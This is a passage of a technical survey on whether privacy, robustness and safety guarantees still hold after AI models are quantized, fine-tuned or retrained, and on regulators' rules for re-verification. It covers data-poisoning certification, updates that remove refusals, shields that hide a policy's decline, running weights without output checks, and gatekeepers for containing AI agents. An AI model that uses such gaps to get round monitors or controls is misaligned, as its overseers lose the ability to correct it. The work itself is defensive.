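Let g be any procedure that takes the trained weights and does not use the private records. By the post-processing theorem, g(M) keeps the guarantee with the same ε and δ as M. Suppose first that g makes no random choices. Then the result of g lies in S exactly when M produces weights that g maps into S. Those weights form a set of possible results of M, and the definition already covers every such set. If g makes random choices, the inequality holds for each of them and therefore on average.

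Rounding to 8 bits, removing the smallest weights and fine-tuning on other people's data are all procedures of this kind. A model trained with a budget of 4 still has a budget of 4 after any or all of them. The theorem applies however large the change is, and nobody has to inspect the new weights.

Further training on the same records raises the budget. Suppose the first round has a budget of 4 and the second has a budget of 2 regardless of its starting weights. The probability of any pair of results can then change by a factor of e⁴ in the first round and e² in the second, or e⁶ overall, so the total budget is 6. The two values of δ also add up. If the second round uses different people's records, the budget is 4 for the first group and 2 for the second. A second round on the same records without noise generally leaves no useful guarantee.

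Later steps can also use the private records in less obvious ways. Some quantization methods use sample data to choose the rounding, and some pruning methods use it to decide which weights matter. If the samples come from the private records, the theorem doesn't apply to that step. It also doesn't apply when a developer tests ten compressed versions on those records and releases the best one. The fine-tuning set must also contain no copies of the private records, because the first round's noise doesn't protect a second copy of Anna's record.

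Some services keep their weights secret and add noise to each answer. *Abstract Gradient Training* describes how to scale this noise to how much one training record could change the model's answer. Quantizing the model can alter that amount, so the service would have to recalculate the noise. The post-processing theorem of differential privacy doesn't cover quantization here, because it applies only to changes made to an answer after the noise is added.

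### Why refusal has no such theorem

Privacy persists because it limits the information that the weights contain about the training data, and a procedure that uses only the weights can't add to that information. Refusal and robustness depend on what the weights compute, which can change when a procedure changes the weights.

Refusal can't have a post-processing theorem like the one for privacy, because the theorem would have to cover every procedure g, including one that discards the trained weights and returns a fixed model that answers every harmful request. That model reveals nothing about the private records, so privacy is perfect, but it never refuses a harmful request.

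Differential privacy limits how far one record can change a model's behaviour. Suppose training has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a model that answers a particular harmful request. Replacing one record with a malicious one can raise that chance to at most about 5.5 percent at a privacy budget of 4, again leaving δ aside. The same limit applies to the quantized model by the post-processing theorem. But with three malicious records, the bound allows the chance to grow by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000, which makes it useless. The bound also only compares the results of training on two datasets, without showing that either gives a safe model.

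### Enclosing every model that training could produce

A developer can guarantee something about a model's behaviour by working out every set of weights that training could reach. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) do this in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* for the case where an attacker can alter a limited number of training examples. Their program trains the model as usual while tracking a range for each weight that includes every value the attacker could cause.

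The box starts as a single point, the initial weights. At each step, the program bounds the gradient of every example for all weights in the box and adds the most that n altered examples could contribute. If the average gradient must lie between Δ_L and Δ_U, the box with lower end θ_L and upper end θ_U becomes

θ_L − α · Δ_U and θ_U − α · Δ_L,

where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a model has one weight θ, currently 1, and the gradient for every clean example is θ − 0.5. Each step uses ten examples and a learning rate of 0.1. Training clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, since otherwise one replaced example could have an unlimited effect. If the attacker replaces one example, nine gradients are 0.5 and the tenth can be anything from −1 to 1. The average is then between 0.35 and 0.55, so θ is between 0.945 and 0.965 after the step. Without the attack it would be 0.95.

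After the last training step, a verifier checks whether every set of weights in the box has the desired property. If so, no permitted alteration of the data could have produced a model without it. With a locally invariant domain, the developer certifies the box first and then forces training to stay inside it. The reachable box can also cover later quantization if the developer widens it by half a grid step before the check, although rounding of intermediate results must still be handled separately.

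Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on fairly small models and short training runs. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to predict household electricity use, making a single pass over about two million examples in roughly 205 steps. For MNIST, they reduced each image to 32 numbers and then trained for only three steps, each using all 60,000 images.

They also simulated an update to a medical classifier that separates normal from abnormal retina scans. They added a rare condition to the training data and changed only the network's dense layer. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model as long as fewer than about 600 scans in each batch of 6,000 had wrong labels. Up to that point, the developer knows that the update has not made the classifier worse than before. (The main text describes half of each batch as scans of the new condition, and the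 appendix 30 percent.)

The guarantee against hidden triggers was much weaker. When the attacker could also alter the images at test time, a change of 0.009 per pixel reduced the guaranteed accuracy to below 50 percent, even with clean training data.

According to the paper, the extra computation usually makes a training step take less than twice as long. A step for a network that predicts steering angles took 53 seconds instead of 42. The step for the retina scans was an exception, taking 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10.

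Deep Partition Aggregation, a simpler method, gave stronger guarantees than the box in every comparison on MNIST. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote, so one altered example can change only one vote. If 1,800 models vote for the right digit and 700 for the runner-up, an attacker must alter at least 550 examples to force a tie. The tests used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the box took a few seconds.

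This voting argument also partly holds after compression. If a developer rounds each model without using training data, each vote still depends on only one part of the data. Rounding may change some votes, so the developer has to count them again, but the rule for turning votes into a guarantee stays the same.

### How fast the enclosure grows

The box widens with every step, partly because the attacker can do more and partly because the calculation is loose. In the example with one weight, a larger weight always has a larger gradient, which pulls it back. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection and combines the largest weight with the smallest gradient, so the width grows by 9 percent per step, plus 0.02 for the newly replaced example. After 20 steps the computed box is 1.02 wide, but the weights the attacker can reach span only 0.19.

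*Abstract Gradient Training* measures the effect on a classifier with ten weights, trained on 128 examples for 14 steps. The attacker may flip one label. The table shows the width of the final box, summed over the ten weights, and the time to compute it. The exact method uses a mixed-integer program, and the linear program is a simplified version of it. Solving several steps together preserves the connections between them.

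| Steps solved together | Interval arithmetic | Linear program | Exact program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2 seconds) | 311.3 (66 seconds) | 198.5 (5 minutes) |
| 5 | – | 243.7 (86 seconds) | 52.2 (15 hours) |
| 14 | – | 207.7 (157 seconds) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

When the program solved all 14 steps together, the box was as small as possible, because for each limit at least one flipped label moved the weight that far. Interval arithmetic gave a box about 22 times as wide. The box grows more slowly with larger batches, which dilute the altered examples, and faster with more layers, more steps and higher learning rates.

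In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) express the training steps and the final predictions as a single mixed-integer program. Solving it finds the worst data-poisoning attack and proves that no other is worse, but they demonstrate this only for small linear models.

Each certificate from these programs applies to one set of initial weights and one order of the examples. A developer who trains again with a different random seed needs a new certificate, even if the data and the code are the same.

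### Proving that a training run took place

A customer who receives only the weights can't see whether the developer really added the noise or clipped the gradients. Privacy in particular leaves no mark that a test could find in the file. The customer therefore needs evidence that a stated procedure A, run on data D with random choices s, produced the weights θ:

θ = A(D, s).

One way to check a training process is to repeat part of it. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves intermediate versions of the weights and records which examples were used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, reruns their training steps and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

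The verifier can't require identical weights, because different hardware rounds sums differently. So the scheme has to accept small deviations, and a dishonest trainer may be able to hide changes within them. The verifier can also miss a forgery if it checks only some of the intervals. If a trainer forges one of 1,000 intervals and the verifier checks 50 at random, the chance of finding the forgery is 5 percent.

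A zero-knowledge proof can cover every training step without showing the verifier the data or the weights. The trainer publishes a commitment, which fixes the data and weights without revealing them, and then proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. This requires encoding the whole calculation as a very large set of equations, which takes a lot of computation for long training runs.

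For differential privacy, the proof must also cover the source of the random numbers. If a trainer tries many seeds and keeps the one whose noise did the least damage, every training step is still correct, but the noise is no longer random and the guarantee fails. The verifier should therefore contribute to the seed after the trainer has committed to the data.

### Proving the size or form of an update

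The method of Shang and colleagues, introduced earlier, avoids most of this computation by proving only a limit on the update Δ. The developer of the original model publishes a commitment to its weights, and the fine-tuner publishes one to the new weights. The proof doesn't depend on how the fine-tuner arrived at Δ, so it also covers weights that someone edited by hand.

To show that Δ has a rank of at most 8, the fine-tuner commits to eight pairs of vectors whose products should add up to Δ. The protocol turns Δ and this sum into polynomials and compares them at a random point drawn after the commitment. If Δ and the sum differ, the polynomials agree at that point with probability below 2⁻²⁴³ for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. The test for changed entries also uses random comparisons. The table shows the resources needed for one matrix of this size, including those for Groth16, a general-purpose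 proof system.

| What the proof shows | Size | Time to check | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm within the limit | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19 seconds |
| Rank at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 29 seconds |
| At most 100 entries changed | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49 seconds |
| Norm within the limit, Groth16 | 192 bytes | 3.2 ms | About 11 hours |

All the proofs for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million weights took a total of 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. They took up 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the changes.

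These figures come from a prototype that only simulates the commitments for the rank test, so a secure version could be considerably slower. Shang and colleagues also prove that short proofs depend on the update having a simple structure. For a general limit on the share of changed weights, a proof that doesn't rely on cryptographic assumptions must grow in proportion to the size of the model.

The norm test has the weakness described earlier, and one experiment is hard to reconcile with it. Shang and colleagues report that the test rejected 498 of 500 changes that were 50 percent over the limit. But with 40 random combinations and the error setting they give, their threshold should reject only about one in eight such changes if each change is spread over many weights. The GPT-2 results are also puzzling, because low-rank fine-tuning normally freezes the layers it isn't applied to, but those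 layers had changed by a norm of between 0.3 and 2.9.

Rounding can invalidate a proof that an update has low rank, even when the fine-tuner was honest. Suppose an update adds the rank-one matrix with rows (0.3, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.2). Its second row is twice its first. Rounded to multiples of 0.5, the rows become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. In a large matrix, rounding can raise the rank from 8 to several thousand. A developer who fine-tunes and then quantizes should therefore commit to the weights before rounding and prove separately that rounding them produces the deployed file.

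### From a limited update to limited behaviour

As noted earlier, a proof about an update supports a conclusion about behaviour only when combined with a certified region of weights. The same is true of a written record of changes, such as a regulator may require. Let F be the set of permitted changes and T a region in which every set of weights has property P. If

θ + Δ lies in T for every Δ in F,

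then a proof that the actual change belongs to F also proves that the new model has property P. This is an inference from the two definitions, and none of the papers described here has tested the combination. It also requires both proofs to refer to the same original weights, and T has to allow all the fine-tuned layers to change at once.

The proof depends on the shapes of F and T. If the region is bounded, a limit on rank alone is not enough, because a rank-one change can be arbitrarily large. A limit on only the number of changed entries fails too, because a single entry can change by any amount. In both cases, the proof also needs a limit on the size of the change.

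A norm limit does bound the change, but it excludes nearly all the changes known to be safe when the certified region is a box. Suppose a certificate covers moves of up to 0.01 for each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The norm limit can't be higher than 0.01, because the whole change could fall on one weight. If the change is spread evenly, each weight may then move by only 0.0000024. The corners of the box, where every weight moves by 0.01, are at a distance of about 41.

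It would be better to certify a ball, which contains all weights within distance ε of its center. Shang and colleagues mention one way to do this, using a Lipschitz constant L that limits how fast the outputs change with the weights. No output can then move by more than L · ε. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.2, so the label stays the same if the old margin was above 0.4. They warn that such bounds can be very conservative. In the GPT-2 test, ε was 3.0 for each feedforward matrix, so the bound would allow large shifts in the outputs even with L = 1.

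### When a sound process produces a bad model

None of these guarantees rules out a bad model, because a sound process can still produce one. A flawless proof of training doesn't help if the training data were harmful. A low-rank update can remove a model's refusals and still pass the rank test. A guarantee that holds on average, or with high probability, allows exceptions.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) gives a guarantee on average. It uses boxes of reachable weights to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The method calculates how much replacing one training example could change the loss, and allows for other training sets being more sensitive. With one reasonable choice of settings, multiplying this value by about 3.9 gives a bound with 95 percent confidence. The largest tests fine-tuned classifiers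 on top of large language models.

The bound limits the average gap over all training sets of the same size drawn from the same source. If that average is 0.02, one training set in 20 could lead to a gap of 0.4 while the rest lead to none. A developer with one finished model learns more about its accuracy by testing it on held-out data.

The objection holds for guarantees of this type, but not for all guarantees. If a verifier has proved a property for the whole box of reachable weights, every model that training could produce has that property, including the one the developer releases. A model can lack the property only if the proof's assumptions were violated, for example because the attacker altered more examples than the proof allows.

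Checking the finished model also can't always replace evidence about the process. Two developers could produce identical weight files, one with a training procedure that adds noise to protect privacy and the other without noise. No test could distinguish the files, but only the first developer could offer a privacy guarantee. Claims about privacy and origin therefore require evidence about the process, although claims about behaviour usually require checking the model itself.

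### Updates that carry their own proof

A developer can also build the check into the update process. In Fulton and Platzer's verification-preserving updates, each new version of a control program comes with its own proof. In their simplest example, the program repeatedly sets a car's acceleration to either a fixed positive value or zero, and the proof shows that the car's speed never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

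Suppose an engineer adds a third choice, braking at 3 metres per second squared. The old proof no longer works, because a car that brakes for long enough would start to roll backwards. If the controller makes a new choice at least every half second, braking can reduce the speed by at most 1.5 metres per second before the next choice. The engineer can therefore add a rule that the car may brake only when its speed is at least 1.5 metres per second, and extend the proof with this calculation.

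If the first version is proved to have a property, and every update comes with a proof that the new version has it too, every version in the chain has the property. A theorem prover can check each new proof automatically and would reject a faulty update, so nobody has to trust the person or program that made it.

Fulton and Platzer also address uncertainty about how the machine's surroundings behave. Their system starts with several sets of equations for the surroundings, each with its own proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts one set, the system discards that set, which may allow it to take more actions. The guarantee holds only if at least one of the original sets is accurate.

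Such updates are practical because each rule in a control program has a clear role in the proof, so the engineer knows which rule the new braking option affects and which step to repair. A weight in a neural network has no such role, since it can affect every output. The nearest equivalent is to reuse the verifier's search tree from the old version. This gives each new version a complete proof, but it has so far worked only for networks small enough to verify in the first place.

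## Placing the guarantee outside the trained weights

Engineers can make a guarantee independent of the weights by designing the network to have the property whatever its weights are, or by adding a separate program that checks or corrects the network's outputs. One proof then covers all later versions of the network, as long as the design or the program stays in place.

### Clipping a controller's output

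Suppose a network f steers a small vehicle, where −1 means full left and 1 means full right. The software doesn't send the network's output directly to the wheels. It sends

u = min(1, max(−1, f(x; θ))).

If the network outputs 0.4, the wheels receive 0.4, but if it outputs 3.7, they receive 1. If retraining on bad data made the network output −250, the wheels would receive −1. The formula keeps u between −1 and 1 for every θ, so the limit also holds after quantization, pruning or merging.

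The guarantee is weak, because a vehicle can steer full left into a wall without exceeding the limit. It can also fail if an overflow makes the network return NaN, the marker for an undefined result, because many clipping functions pass NaN on unchanged. The usual floating-point formats represent limits of −1 and 1 exactly, but a limit of 0.3 becomes about 0.30005 in fp16, which is slightly too high. The engineer should round such a limit inwards.

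### Projecting onto a permitted set

Clipping is the simplest case of projection, which replaces the network's raw output with the nearest permitted one. In *Pinet* (2025), the final output is

y = the point z in C(x) that minimises ‖z − f(x; θ)‖²,

where C(x) is the set of outputs permitted for input x. If two non-negative outputs may add up to at most 1 and the network returns (0.9, 0.5), the projection gives (0.7, 0.3). *ENFORCE* (2025) describes projection methods as adding layers without trainable weights after the output, so training has nothing in them to change.

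The set of permitted outputs can depend on the input. For example, a car's largest permitted steering angle might shrink as its speed rises. *CAffNet* (2026) proves that its network's outputs satisfy linear constraints of this kind for every input, provided the permitted set is never empty. If one rule requires an output of at least 0.5 in rain and another allows at most 0.3 at night, no output is permitted on a rainy night. The engineer has to rule out such conflicts for all inputs.

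Curved constraints are harder because computing the nearest permitted point may be impractical. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) approximates the constraints with linear ones, corrects the output, and repeats both steps. Under certain regularity conditions, this brings the violation below any chosen tolerance. An engineer who needs the original limit to hold strictly can tighten it by that tolerance first.

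Rounding after the projection can break the constraint again. The outputs 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28 add up to 1, but rounded to tenths they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1. Rounding down gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8. This is acceptable if the total must be at most 1, but not if it must equal 1.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound

A construction can also limit how sensitive a network is to its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. A network made only of such layers has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1. As in the Lipschitz certification described earlier, the margin m between the two highest scores then gives a certified radius, which is

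m / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises.

One such layer computes its weight matrix from freely trainable numbers θ as

W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

where θᵀ is θ with rows and columns swapped and exp is the matrix exponential. If θ is a 2 × 2 matrix, W is always a rotation, and training can change only the angle. A rotation preserves all distances, so no update to θ can make the layer more sensitive.

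The limit on L still holds after retraining, but an image's certified radius may shrink because training changes the margin. If fine-tuning lowers an image's margin from 0.7 to 0.2, the radius falls from 0.49 to 0.14. The developer needs to run the network only once to compute the new radius.

Other methods of limiting L don't guarantee the limit after ordinary fine-tuning. Some add a penalty to the training loss, which moves the weights towards the permitted matrices but doesn't guarantee that they reach them. Others use a special optimiser to keep each matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves all distances. Brau and colleagues point out that an ordinary training step generally leaves the set of orthogonal matrices, so a customer who fine-tunes with a standard optimiser would lose the guarantee. They include *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales Lipschitz-based certification to models with a billion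 parameters, among the methods that need a special optimiser.

Even the exponential construction protects a network only if θ is what gets trained. A developer can save time by computing W once and storing it, but a customer who receives only W can then change it in any way.

Rounding or pruning W can break the bound too. The table shows this for a 45-degree rotation matrix, whose four entries are all 0.707 or −0.707.

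| Version of W | Most that one layer can stretch a distance | Bound for ten such layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Rounded to multiples of 1/128 (8 bits) | 1.005 | 1.06 |
| Rounded to multiples of 0.25 | 1.061 | 1.80 |
| One entry removed | 1.144 | 3.84 |

Removing a weight makes this layer more sensitive because that weight had been cancelling part of another weight's effect. If the software still uses L = 1 after rounding to multiples of 0.25, it will report a radius of 0.36 for an image whose certified radius is only 0.20.

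The developer can correct this by measuring how much each rounded matrix stretches distances and multiplying the results to get a new L. If a measurement is too low, the certified radius will be too large. This can happen with the power method, a common choice, if it is stopped early, because it approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues recommend using a method that bounds the value from above, such as Gram iteration.

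Programming errors can also invalidate these certificates. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a flawed certifier classified a model as robust on 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tests found critical errors in existing implementations of orthogonal and similar layers.

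Ordinary language models can't use this guarantee because of their attention layers. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its sensitivity has no upper limit, just as the slope of x² keeps growing with x. Researchers have built modified attention layers whose sensitivity is bounded, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

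### Monotonic networks

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A lender might require this of a credit score, so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. The network is monotonic in an input if no weight on any path from that input to the output is negative and no activation function ever decreases. A developer can guarantee the first condition by using θ² as the weight and training θ, since a square can't be negative.

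Compression does less harm here than it does to an orthogonal layer. Rounding to the nearest point of a grid that includes zero cannot make a positive weight negative. Pruning sets weights to zero, and the average of two non-negative weights is also non-negative. Rounding the intermediate results is also harmless if the machine adds the numbers in the same order for both applicants, because rounding never makes the larger of two numbers the smaller.

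However, rounding may stop the score from responding to income. On a grid with steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 becomes zero. The property still holds because the score doesn't fall as income rises. As with the orthogonal layer, a customer who fine-tunes the stored weights instead of θ can make them negative.

### Replacing unsafe actions

Many safety properties depend on what an action leads to, so a fixed limit on the output isn't enough. A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a function ∇ that gives the set of allowed actions for each state s. If the agent's policy π chooses the action π(s), the system carries out

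π(s) if π(s) is in ∇(s), and otherwise another action from ∇(s).

As long as ∇(s) is never empty, the system only ever carries out allowed actions, however someone has retrained π.

Suppose a robot can raise or lower its speed by one square per step. It is moving at three squares per step, with three free squares between it and a wall. If it brakes now, it moves two squares, then one, and stops at the wall. If it keeps its speed, it moves three squares without hitting the wall, but on the next step it can slow only to two squares per step, so it crashes. The shield therefore has to block an action that does no immediate damage. To find such actions in advance, the program that builds the shield needs a model of how the robot moves.

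The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) with applying this idea to learning agents. The idea itself is older, and *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces it to the simplex architecture, in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one.

When the result of an action is uncertain, a shield may have to allow some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to avoid slipping into lava. One shield blocked actions with a risk above 1 percent, and another blocked those above 0.1 percent. Both kept violations rare, and the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule, so its reward would have been a poor measure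 of its safety.

Small risks can add up over many actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends an earlier kind of shield to safety requirements that cover long periods.

### The verified gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for much more capable AI systems. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The system can't act on the world until the verifier has approved its output. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which set out a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls such a safeguard a gatekeeper. The programme's possible uses include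 power grids and clinical trials.

Whether the guarantee survives an update depends on what the verifier examines. If it checks every output before use, the guarantee still holds after the weights change, but if it proves in advance that a particular network will behave safely in the modelled environment, a retrained network needs a new proof. Dalrymple and colleagues include both options, and the workflow in *Safeguarded AI* relies on proofs about networks that training has made easier to verify.

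The main advantage of checking each output is that nobody has to understand the network. The specification and the world model can also be public, so regulators and other outsiders can dispute them.

But the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

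(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this probability is 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. One suggestion is to approve a system for a limited time, after which it must be approved again or switch to a safe mode. Another is to monitor whether the world behaves as the model predicts. A moving car can't switch off its controller when the model turns out to be wrong, so it needs a trustworthy backup controller.

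Some recent shields update their models. The shield in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair* detects when an assumption about the environment has failed, repairs the specification and builds a new shield from it. It can only do this after the failure, which may be too late. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* uses data from the agent's experience. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because the agent has to try unfamiliar actions to provide the data.

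According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme has since cancelled its machine-learning phase because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. In a new version of *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, Nora Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme had moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

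ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page also describes eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents. Containment is less ambitious than a gatekeeper that predicts an agent's effects on the world, but it suits models whose weights change. A proof that a program can't reach a certain network address, for example, doesn't depend on which model is running inside the container.

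### What an output check cannot cover

A check works only for properties that a program can decide from the output and the world model. For example, a DNA synthesiser can compare every order with a list of forbidden sequences, whichever AI system or person placed the order. No comparable test exists for "do not help with a harmful plan".

Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the AI system believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Context also makes harm harder to judge, because the same instructions can help a locksmith or a burglar, and a user can split a harmful plan into questions that each look innocent.

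A developer can have a second language model judge the answers, but this relies on measurements of the judge instead of a proof. Fine-tuning the first model doesn't change the judge's weights, but it can lead to answers unlike any the developer tested the judge on.

The check also applies only to the copy of the network that runs behind it. Anyone who holds the weights can run them without the shield, and removing a clipping step may only require deleting one line of code. Output checks therefore suit a company that keeps the model on its own servers, or a manufacturer that builds the check into equipment. They can't protect an open-weight model, although a check in the DNA synthesiser would still stop a forbidden order from such a model.

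### What a shield can hide

Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can keep an agent's actions safe after any retraining while hiding that the policy itself is no longer safe. In their Frozen Lake test, unrestricted retraining made most episodes unsafe, but with a correct shield the record would have shown no unsafe episodes. The operator might notice the problem only when the shield failed or someone ran the agent without it.

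Training a policy with a shield can make the policy more dependent on it. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding*, one advantage of a shield is that the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error. But the agent may then never learn to stay safe without the shield.

The operator can detect much of the hidden decline by counting how often the shield intervenes. If the shield replaced 2 of 10,000 actions before an update and 300 of 10,000 afterwards under the same conditions, the policy has become less safe even though no accident has happened. In Frozen Lake, the operator would have noticed the problem this way, because the retrained agent would have needed the shield in about nine out of ten episodes.

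In Poisoned Apple, the intervention count would have stayed at zero because the retrained agent never reached the states where its choices were unsafe. The operator should therefore also test the policy without its shield in a simulation, placing it in each critical state and recording its action. Testing the old and new policies in the same states also shows whether a rise in interventions comes from the update or from a more dangerous environment.

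## Deciding which changes require a new verification

Most developers cannot repeat every proof and test after each update, though that would be safest, so they need a rule for deciding when old evidence no longer applies to the model they ship. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and AI have written or proposed such rules, and the developers of the largest models have adopted their own.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

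In the US, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from new data, this could mean a submission for every retrained version. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers seek approval for future changes together with the device, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes its three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps:

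- The description of modifications lists each planned change.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that manufacturers can check by testing, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or adding support for another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. If the software updates itself, the FDA suggests setting boundaries for the updates. A certified region of weights could define these boundaries.

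Suppose a plan lets the maker of a program that flags suspicious moles retrain it, provided that it still detects at least 90 percent of the melanomas in a test set (the numbers are invented). The maker would need a new submission to sell a version that detects 88 percent, but not one that detects 92 percent. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a change still needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails its criteria. The FDA's recommendations are not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from it, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it.

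A version can meet a fixed criterion by luck. If the test set contains 200 melanomas, a version with a true detection rate of 88 percent still has about a 23 percent chance of reaching 90 percent on the test. If the maker tries five such versions on separate test sets, the chance that at least one passes is about 72 percent. The plan should limit the number of attempts, or at least require the maker to report them all.

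The FDA also has a rule that limits gradual decline. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. A changed version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

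Developers of language models could adopt the same rule and compare each update with the first approved version. If they instead compared it with the previous version and allowed the refusal rate to fall by up to one percentage point, ten updates could all pass while lowering the rate from 98 to 88 percent.

Plans are harder to write for devices that run on another company's language model. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper about such devices on August 18. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency notes that these devices could change when the underlying model, the prompts, document retrieval or the safeguards around the model change. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model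 as well as their own product. The discussion paper sets no policy, and the FDA is accepting comments until October 19.

### Testing the converted model in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats the conversion of a trained model as a step that needs its own verification. *CoDANN II* (2021), its joint report with the company Daedalean, describes a W-shaped development process. Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. The W adds a second V for machine learning. Engineers train the model and verify it, then implement it for the aircraft and verify the implemented version, called the inference model.

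EASA's machine-learning guidance also separates the two checks and includes configuration management, which tracks the versions. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has worked on a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that also distinguishes designing a model from implementing it.

This rule fits the technical evidence best of those discussed here, because rounding can invalidate robustness proofs that held for the trained model. The second check therefore has to cover robustness as well as accuracy.

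EASA has not yet turned all of this into binding rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

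### Modified systems and models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the change, that company becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications, much as under an FDA predetermined change control plan.

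The requirements include accuracy and robustness, so quantization could be a substantial modification even though the system's purpose stays the same. However, the provider often has to test the quantized system to find out whether it is. The rule therefore determines who needs a new formal assessment, but a developer can't use it to decide which tests to skip. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

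For general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with a numerical threshold. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. (The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.)

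The threshold does not apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the guidelines treat all of that company's further training as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes. Another company that exceeds the threshold normally has duties only for its own modification, such as documenting it and summarizing the added training data. But if the model it modifies has systemic risk, the company must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

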